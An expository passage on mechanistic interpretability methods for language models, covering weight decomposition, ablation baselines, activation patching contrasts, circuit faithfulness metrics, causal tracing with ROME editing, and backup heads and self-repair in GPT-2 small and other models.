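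On each input, every piece gets a causal importance g between 0 and 1. It estimates how far the piece can shrink without changing the output. A piece with an importance of 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can lose all of it. Measuring this directly would take too many runs, so the method learns to predict it:

1. For each piece, a small network predicts g on the current input.
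2. The method draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each piece and multiplies the piece by g + (1 − g)r, which lies somewhere between g and 1.
3. It runs the model with these weakened pieces and penalises any change in the output.
4. It also penalises high values of g. Otherwise the predictor could play safe by giving every piece an importance of 1.

Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions together, while a further penalty keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights.

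This test is stricter than ordinary ablation because the output must be preserved when unimportant pieces are removed in any combination and by any amount. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one does not, so both count as important. Removing an important piece on its own may also leave the output unchanged if later layers compensate for its loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish causal importance from ordinary causal dependence.

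The values also depend on how heavily step 4 penalises importance. In a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, a well-chosen penalty gave one piece of the input matrix per function. With a weaker penalty, several pieces counted as important for the same function. A stronger penalty pushed the importances far below 1, and the model no longer reproduced the original output well.

A follow-up, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), applies the approach to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Random draws rarely find the most harmful combinations, so the new method also searches for the ablations that damage the output most. On average, the model needs 205 of its roughly 10,000 active pieces at each token position.

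The follow-up also explains why it matters to test removing different combinations of pieces. Someone could make up a separate piece of weights for each training example, chosen so that this piece alone produces the right output. Each piece would be important only on its own example, and the decomposition would look perfect if all the other pieces were always removed together. But it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network computes. Leaving a random selection of the other pieces in place shows the flaw, because they interfere with the output.

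The learned decomposition only partly passes this stricter test. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, but 40.2 after 320 steps. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a thorough search can add up faint interference from pieces that play almost no part in the normal run. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough. Until that is settled, an importance of 0 means that a piece can be removed under the ablations tried so far.

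They also argue that working on the weights avoids having to choose a baseline in activation space. That is true, but zero is still the reference value, because shrinking a piece of the weights to nothing sets its contribution to zero, by the same algebra as the edit to W above. Zero is less arbitrary here than in ordinary zero ablation, because training favors pieces that can shrink to zero harmlessly whenever the network isn't using them.

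A matrix can be split into pieces in many ways, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that the weights alone don't determine which split matches the network's own mechanisms. The paper's method ties each piece to a feature in the network's activations, and it works on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B. In a test on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five examples. It succeeded 62% of the time with pieces from this method and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with pieces from the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

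But the gain in readability changes what the score measures. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that its effects were mixed or negative. In their method, a piece counts as important whenever its feature is active, and training requires only that the active pieces together reproduce the matrix's output.

### Which interventions count

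Philosophers of biology face a similar problem in the dispute over causal parity between genes and the rest of the cell. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) looked for a basis for singling out genes that doesn't depend on biologists' interests, and proposed that biologists pick out actual difference makers.

*Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber, 2017) defines X as an actual difference maker for Y in a population if X causes Y, Y varies in that population, the relationship holds under at least some of the conditions found there, and the variation in X accounts for at least part of the variation in Y. For example, many things could change a fruit fly's eye color, but if only one gene varies among the flies in a laboratory, that gene is the actual difference maker and the rest are only potential ones.

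Mean, resample and optimal ablation come close to counting only components that vary over the dataset, since a component that doesn't vary scores zero however much the network's performance depends on it. Zero ablation also counts potential difference makers, which don't vary over the dataset but would change the output if they did.

Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, objects that choosing a population both specifies the effect to be explained and limits which causes can vary, which affects which causes are picked out. The same is true of choosing a dataset. A component that handles grammar common to all the Mary-and-John templates might hardly vary on those prompts, and would then score close to zero under mean ablation, even though it might vary a great deal on ordinary text.

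Weber has a different worry, about populations without variation. Reticulocytes (immature red blood cells) make only hemoglobin, so their messenger RNA, the working copy of the gene, is not an actual difference maker, even though it does the same job as in any other cell. A network analogue would be an attention head that copies names, tested only on prompts whose answer is "Mary". Mean ablation would give the head a score near zero, although it still copies the name.

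If we consider possible variation instead, too many causes count as specific. A cell reads mRNA three letters at a time, and transfer RNA (tRNA) brings the matching amino acid for each triplet. Changing the mRNA changes the protein. But someone who could swap the tRNA molecules after every step could make any sequence of amino acids from one unchanging mRNA, even one that repeats a single letter. By Woodward's standard of specificity, tRNA would then control the protein as finely as mRNA does, yet biologists regard tRNA as part of the machinery that builds the protein.

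Weber proposes counting only biologically normal interventions, meaning changes that a natural process such as mutation can produce and that the organism can survive. Many changes to mRNA qualify, but a change to the tRNA does not, because it alters all the other proteins the cell is making and kills the cell. An experimenter might avoid this by swapping only the molecules needed for one protein and removing them straight afterwards, but no natural process does that. Among the causes that pass the test, genes and mRNA are the most specific.

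Setting a head to zero can resemble swapping the tRNA, because the effect is real but may arise only in a state that the system never reaches by itself. This is a good reason to take replacement values from the network's activity on real text. But Weber also requires the rest of the system to keep working, and a value from an unrelated prompt can fail that requirement even though the network produced it. Copying the value from a prompt that differs only in its names comes closest to meeting both requirements. The best constant may leave the network working better than any other fixed value would, and still be one that no text produces.

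The analogy is weakest in defining "normal." Survival gives biologists a standard that doesn't depend on what they want to explain, and networks have nothing comparable. Researchers can measure how common an activation is on training text, but Weber says explicitly that his notion isn't statistical, and a state that is rare in training may be the one that matters when a model behaves badly. In *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes* (2017), Weber replaces normality with biological possibility, which comes in degrees. The fewer or easier the edits that lead from one genome to another, the more possible the result. A graded notion would suit replacement values better because they can be closer to normal activity or farther from it, but it would still need a measure of distance that reflects how later layers respond.

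Biologists sometimes use artificial interventions too. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* cites tRNA as a counterexample to considering only natural interventions, because Peter Schultz's laboratory engineered artificial versions that have become useful in research. The paper proposes counting fine-grained influence on living processes whether it arises naturally or artificially. Similarly, researchers who want to steer a model have good reason to care about an unnatural activation that reliably controls its output. But the effect of that activation is poor evidence of what the component does when nobody interferes.

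### The same score for different jobs

An ablation score measures how much the output depends on a component having its normal value instead of the replacement value, however well the researcher chooses the replacement. Suppose the invented head wrote 11 for the second name and 9 for the first, with later layers adjusted to match. Every score in the table would stay the same. The same would be true if the two numbers stood for a singular and a plural verb. To find out what each number does, a researcher would have to set the head's output to 9 and then to 11, and see which word the model produces each time.

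## Activation patching and the contrast it tests

Activation patching comes close to that experiment. It can show that the output shifts towards the donor prompt's answer, whereas ablation usually shows only that the original answer became less likely.

### Three runs and two directions

*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting interpretability techniques for non-experts, illustrates the procedure with two landmarks:

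1. In the clean run, the model gets "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
2. In the donor run, it gets "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component with its saved value from the donor run. All later layers then recompute.

If the model now answers "Paris", changing that one component was enough to change the answer. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest, so testing all the attention heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts.

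Researchers often start with a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and change or scramble its key words to make a corrupted prompt. They can then patch in either direction, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call noising and denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Noising puts activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see which patches break the answer, and it tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behavior. Denoising puts activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to see which patches restore the answer, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior.

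The two patching directions can identify different components, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. Suppose component C takes input from A and B, and only C affects the output directly. All three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| | Corrupted value of A put into the clean run | Clean value of A put into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate (C needs both A and B) | The answer breaks | Nothing changes |
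| OR gate (C needs only one of them) | Nothing changes | The answer returns |

With an AND gate, restoring A alone doesn't restore the output, because B still has its corrupted value. With an OR gate, corrupting A alone doesn't change the output, because B is enough to produce it. Lewis's Sergeant and Major form an OR gate, since the soldiers would advance on either order alone, and backup heads can create something similar in a network. An unchanged output therefore doesn't establish that the relevant information was elsewhere, contrary to what *PatchLens* tells readers.

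Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is two random words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron in the clean run breaks the answer. In the corrupted run, restoring the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back. The neuron's clean value already reflects everything that earlier layers did in the clean run, so a component can restore an answer without having done most of the work. (Patching the whole residual stream is the extreme case.)

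A different corrupted prompt would change this result. If it replaced only "Nobel" with a random word, it would still contain "Peace", and restoring the head would be sufficient. Whether a component is sufficient or necessary therefore depends on what the two prompts have in common.

### Only the difference counts

Patching gives a score of zero to any component with the same activity on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can reveal components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that register that the answer should be a country, although the model needs those too.

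Philosophers call an explanation contrastive if it accounts for one outcome rather than a particular alternative. The dial's position explains why a radio is playing station 5 rather than station 3, and the power switch explains why it is playing station 5 rather than nothing. Patching gives contrastive explanations, which helps set aside enabling conditions because they are often the same in both runs.

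The choice of contrast matters a great deal on the Mary-and-John prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored one attention head at a time in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean for all heads. With the logit difference as the readout, two ways of corrupting the prompt gave very different lists:

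- Changing the second "John" to "Mary" led to the detection of three of the four S-Inhibition heads, but only one of the three Name Movers.
- Replacing the first two names with random ones, and leaving the last "John" alone, led to the detection of all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers. No other head passed the threshold.

The circuit explains most of these results. In the second experiment, the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary", so S-Inhibition heads can't recover the name by redirecting the Name Movers' attention. Only restoring a head that writes the name itself can recover it. In the first experiment, both names are present and the Name Movers attend to the wrong one. Restoring one S-Inhibition head corrects several Name Movers, while restoring one Name Mover corrects only its own output, which is probably why two Name Movers fell below the threshold.

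Either experiment alone would have missed all or most of a class of heads. Both lists are correct, because the experiments test different things about the same sentence.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend working out in advance what each change to the prompt can reveal. For a clean prompt of the form "John and Mary … John", where the answer is "Mary", the options include:

| Donor prompt | Its answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
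|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The answer and its place in the sentence |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The answer, but not its place |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | The answer's place, but not the answer |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and whether one repeats |

The third donor is useful for testing the S-Inhibition heads, even though the answer is "Mary" on both prompts. These heads mostly signal a position, and in this donor run they reduce the Name Movers' attention to the second name. If a researcher copied the activity of all four heads into the clean run, the Name Movers should attend less to "Mary", the second name in the clean prompt, and the model should answer "John", which is wrong on both prompts. That result would be much better evidence of what these heads do than a large drop in the logit difference. With the second donor, the position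 signal is the same in both runs, so the S-Inhibition heads should score low.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses contrasts like this to test claims about what a component does. In one example, a multiple-choice prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the donor prompt labels them P to S and the second is correct. If the patched activity represents the position of the right option, the model should answer "B". If it represents the letter to output, the model should answer "Q". On easy school science questions, with directions trained to represent each variable, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer 84% of the time for position and 99% for the letter at the best layer. The same method reached only 65% for the carried digit in two-digit addition. In that test, copying "no carry" from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should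 make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

A single pair of prompts samples only two states of a component. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) set components to values partway between clean and donor activity. This samples more states, but they all lie on one line, and there may be no prompt that produces the intermediate values. They also prove that, in idealised cases, patching one component at a time can miss interactions.

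Using two contrasts for one prompt can also separate sources of information that usually agree. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied how four language models read short Python functions whose names or comments contradict the code in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*. Starting from a consistent function, they changed either a word in the name or comment, such as "even" to "odd", or the code itself, such as 0 to 1. They then patched the residual stream between the consistent and conflicting versions in both directions. When the models predicted a function's output, the positions that mattered were those of the changed words or code in early layers, those a few tokens later in middle layers, and those at the end of the prompt in late layers. These results trace where the conflicting information travels but don't identify the heads or MLPs that resolve the conflict.

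### How the readout changes the answer

Researchers often rescale a restoring patch so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means as good as the clean run:

score = (M(patched) − M(corrupted)) / (M(clean) − M(corrupted))

When M is the logit difference, a patch can raise the score without restoring anything. Suppose the corrupted prompt mirrors the clean one, with logit differences of −3 and 3. A patch that damages the model until it has no preference between the names gives a difference of 0, and therefore a score of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately for this reason, though they still trust the logit difference more than other readouts.

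Probability has a different flaw, because it can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. Patching the Negative Name Mover 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, too little to be detected. When they replaced all three names, the original answer had a probability of only 0.0005, so neither Negative Name Mover could be detected. The logit difference detected both heads.

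How much a probability changes also depends heavily on how likely the word already was. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A component that does the same thing on every prompt can therefore look decisive on some and irrelevant on others.

A third option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions, which reflects changes in the probability of every word in the vocabulary. This suits a researcher who wants to detect any effect. On the Mary-and-John prompts, it would also pick up a patch that made the model more likely to continue with "the", even though that change is unrelated to choosing between the names.

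### Scoring a whole circuit

The same choices arise when researchers test a proposed circuit by replacing everything outside it. They usually report faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps. The 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit kept 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the method. When they replaced individual connections between components instead of whole components, and kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, median faithfulness rose well above 100%. Using activity from another prompt instead of an average lowered the scores, as did replacing activity at every token position.

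The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues took a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave much higher figures. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The first method gives 98% and the second gives 538%, because the second prompt alone scores 1,000%. In the real data, some prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. So although the average was 87%, the circuit did far better or far worse than the full model on many prompts.

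Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms, so there should have been no dispute about the right circuit. In one of them, a connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under patching from another input, which leaves it intact. Three automated methods had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but all three recovered the right circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define it and to search for it.

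Later work still reports ratios far outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. The first circuit gives the right continuation a much larger advantage than the full model does, presumably because it leaves out components that reduce that advantage.

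The *MIB* benchmark addresses some of these problems by convention. It fixes the donor prompt for every test prompt and computes faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It also splits faithfulness into two scores, one that rewards good performance and one that penalizes departures from the full model's behavior in either direction. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 does well on the first score and poorly on the second.

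Mueller, Geiger and colleagues compared ways of finding circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The average departure from the full model was 0.03 for circuits found with a fast estimate of patching from the paired prompt, 0.29 when they used means as replacements, 0.30 with optimal ablation and 0.75 for random circuits. The benchmark tests every circuit with the paired prompts, which favors a method that searches with the same contrast, so the result is weaker evidence against optimal ablation than it appears.

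More surprisingly, running the actual patches didn't always give better results than estimating their effects. Exact patching of each connection scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where a fast estimate did better, at 0.15. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that this happened because they ran the exact method on fewer examples, since it takes more compute, and because the effect of replacing one connection may not predict the effect of replacing many together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark, found that combining several methods and dropping components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. The benchmark has made methods easier to compare, but a circuit's score still depends on which pairs of prompts are chosen.

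### Tracing facts and editing them

The best-known use of patching is an attempt to find where a language model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They used a method they called causal tracing, in which they corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", and then restored clean activity at one token position and layer at a time.

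Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the model's answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject when they process its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

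They tested this by editing the weights with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP as a lookup table that maps a key vector, which stands for the subject, to a value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds the key for "Space Needle", searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and adds a small correction to the matrix so that the key produces this value. On a standard test of such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, so the tracing and editing results seemed to confirm each other.

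Zhang and Nanda found that the tracing result depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Adding noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping in another subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", gave a much weaker one. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. Restoring several neighboring MLPs together also raised the peak, to 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately.

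Noise may also stop the network from working normally. On clean Mary-and-John prompts, the Name Movers gave 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the Name Movers split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks, though. For addition and subtraction in the larger model GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave sharper peaks than adding noise. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise had largely fallen out of use.

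Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing shows where to edit. They used ROME at nine layers to edit each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For every fact and layer, they compared the tracing score with the success of the edit, measured by the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, the two should rise together. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing score alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

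Some of this must be a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. The failures at the last layer probably account for much of the large figure for the choice of layer. But Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer to a noisy prompt. On this task, the tracing score predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

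The result refutes the assumption that the layer with the highest tracing score for a fact is the best place to edit it, but it doesn't show that the traced activity is irrelevant to recalling the fact. Tracing measures what a layer's activity contributes to the answer under a particular corruption, while an edit tests what the layer can contribute once its weights are changed. An edit could work at several layers, so its success doesn't reveal where the model normally recalls the fact.

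The same reasoning weakens the original argument, because a successful edit is then poor evidence that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact. That would explain why edits work throughout the middle layers, but not why they also work at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

Researchers still use tracing to choose which layer to edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer toy model, found higher scores for the first MLP, and edited that one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a non-transformer language model, used the safer method of trying edits at different layers and measuring how well each one worked.

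## Redundancy, compensation and stability across contexts

Removing a component that a network relies on can leave its output almost unchanged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed all three Name Mover heads, which write the answer on Mary-and-John prompts, from GPT-2 small at once. The logit difference on these prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

Backup heads explain much of this. The eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups directly contributed 0.57 logits to the logit difference in the normal run and 1.68 after the Name Movers were removed. When Gong and colleagues held these heads at their outputs from the normal run after the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

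### Total and direct effects

A backup head can hide most of another head's contribution. In an invented network, head P adds 2.0 to the logit difference, backup head Q adds 0.2 and everything else adds 1.0. If P writes nothing, Q's contribution rises to 1.7, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5.

| Intervention | From P | From Q | From the rest | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
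| None | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 | |
| Ablate P and let Q respond | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Ablate P and hold Q at 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Ablate Q | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

P's total effect is 0.5 and its direct effect is 2.0. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, so it misses three quarters of what P adds in the normal run. Both numbers are correct, but the total effect is useful to an engineer checking whether the model still works without P, while a researcher studying what P adds in the normal run needs the direct effect. A score for direct effects on the logits would mostly miss the contribution of the S-Inhibition heads, however, because they work by changing where the Name Movers attend.

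Ablating P and Q separately causes drops that sum to 0.7, but ablating both together causes a drop of 2.2. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, removing the Name Movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

Q would be even harder to find if it wrote nothing until P was removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing. No score based only on these measurements of the intact network can distinguish the two.

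To address this, they ablate each head twice, once in the intact network and once with the Name Movers already removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score from the intact network did so 67% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. When they instead first removed other trios of heads that did about as much damage, the 94% fell to 40%, so the growth depends on which heads are missing. However, the method requires a researcher to already know which heads to remove first.

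### Two rocks and one bottle

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard philosophical example of this problem to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have been enough to break it, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it pre-empts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle had she missed. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the simple counterfactual test, as the Major's order did.

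Mueller classes backup heads as pre-emption, and says that ablation would find the first cause and miss only the backup. That seems too optimistic, because if the backup compensates fully, removing the first cause doesn't change the output, and ablation misses both. The backups in GPT-2 small compensate only partly, which is why the Name Movers still get a small score.

Overdetermination is harder to find than pre-empted backups, because a researcher can look for backups by first removing a component known to matter, while a search for overdetermination has no known component to start from. Mueller imagines two neurons that can each push a third close to its maximum. Removing either one barely changes the third, so a search through single neurons would discard both. He recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. He also recommends more varied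 prompts, because two neurons that do the same thing on one kind of text may differ on another. He concedes that, when he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions usually add up, so each cause has some measurable effect.

Redundancy can also look like compensation. In the example from Khemais, patching either of two components flips a decision and ablating either one doesn't, but no later component responds to the ablation. A low ablation score is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and it isn't evidence of a backup either.

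Mueller's other argument is that causal dependence doesn't always carry through a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. Likewise, component A may affect component B, and B may affect the output, without A affecting the output. The two links do imply that A affects the output if A can put B into every one of its states and every path from A to the output runs through B. Transformers rarely meet these conditions, because many components feed into B and the residual stream carries information around it.

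A circuit that includes only components with a measurable effect on the answer will leave out some of the steps that produced it. Mueller found an example in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. One feature in the circuit promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit fed into it. When he measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the model's answer, he found a chain of features leading to it. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the second detected series of numbers, and those in the third detected increasing series.

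### How much later layers compensate

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that when they ablated an attention layer in a language model, later layers changed their behavior and partly compensated for the ablation. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Other researchers call it self-repair.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out an exact account of where the lost contribution goes on Mary-and-John prompts. They ablated the heads that retrieve the answer and split the result into four terms:

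drop in the logit difference = direct contribution lost − suppression released − backup response − effect of normalisation

The released suppression comes from heads like the Negative Name Movers, which normally lower the logit of the name that other heads have retrieved. When the retrieval heads write less, these heads suppress the name less. The backup response is the net change in all the remaining heads and MLPs. Normalisation matters because the network rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits, and losing a contribution changes the scale.

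After ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, three responses restored a total of 0.97 logits. The backup response restored 0.51 logits, released suppression 0.32 and normalisation 0.14.

How much a model compensates for an ablation varies with its size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not restored. An ordinary ablation score for the same direct contribution would therefore be about −0.05 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest.

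This is partly because the small model has more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally subtract 1.1 logits, a quarter of its logit difference, while those in the large model subtract 0.2. The other heads also respond less in the large model.

These experiments used zero ablation, so some of the response may be to an unfamiliar input rather than to the loss of information. But the pattern also appeared when Gupta and colleagues left the heads running and rounded their weights coarsely. In the smallest model, ten heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

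Layers also counteract each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average between neighboring layers was about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reverses what the previous one added. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. This correction develops during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21%.

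In such a model, weakening one layer automatically weakens the correction in the next, which offsets part of the damage without any backup. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in two model families, including GPT-2, so it can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was already there. They gave four language models true and false statements to judge and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to a series of values. A dose λ of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the matching statement with the opposite verdict, and 0 is halfway between.

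If a later component is a backup that switches on, its contribution should stay flat as the dose falls and then rise past some threshold. If it is a counterweight that always pushes against the neuron, its contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = own part + γλ

The slope γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a relay, which passes the neuron's signal on. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the chosen neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

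The evidence for a graded response is good but covers a limited range. The linear relationship holds only between the normal value and the opposite one, and zero ablation often lands outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be very different for other directions. Still, the results of Gong and colleagues fit a graded response better than a switch, because the eight backups in GPT-2 small already contributed in the normal run and contributed more with each additional Name Mover removed.

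If a backup component responds only above some threshold, a small enough intervention would not trigger it, and a researcher could then measure the original component by itself. A component whose compensation is graded responds to small changes too, so a smaller intervention doesn't keep compensation from affecting the score.

### Stability and the state of the rest of the network

Woodward calls a causal relationship stable to the degree that it still holds when background conditions change. The link between Samantha's genes and her illiteracy is unstable. Few relationships hold under every change, so a claim of stability has to specify a range of conditions. For a network component, these conditions include the prompt and what every other component is doing.

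Woodward also calls a system modular to the degree that some of its causal relationships can change while others stay intact. Modularity is one form of stability, and researchers rely on it when they score heads one at a time and then add the scores or combine the heads into a circuit.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) measures how far a head's effect depends on the rest of the network by patching each head in both directions between a clean prompt and a donor prompt with three random names. Replacing the output of Name Mover 9.9 in the clean run lowered the logit difference by 0.294, while putting its clean output into the donor run raised the logit difference by 2.575. The gap of −2.281 is an interaction, which measures how much the head's effect changes with the prompt the rest of the network is processing. Among the heads of GPT-2 small, 9.9 ranks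 twelfth when patched in the clean run and first when patched in the donor run.

They prove that the interaction vanishes if the later layers respond purely additively to the changes, and that its possible size shrinks as the two prompts become more alike. When they swapped only the names in the prompt, the rank correlation between the two measurements was 0.92. With three random names it was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Similar prompts give more consistent scores, but they can also hide components. None of the four Induction heads would rank in the top 26 with swapped names, although one ranks second with random names.

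The effect of a group of heads can change sign with context, in which case no single number describes the group's contribution to the task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs have been replaced.

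In the same experiments, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like Name Movers, but three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. Those three look more like weaker Name Movers than backups. Head 10.2 fits the "backup" label better, because its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers were disabled. Disabling them also changed head 11.2 from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

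### Two lines in the space of joint states

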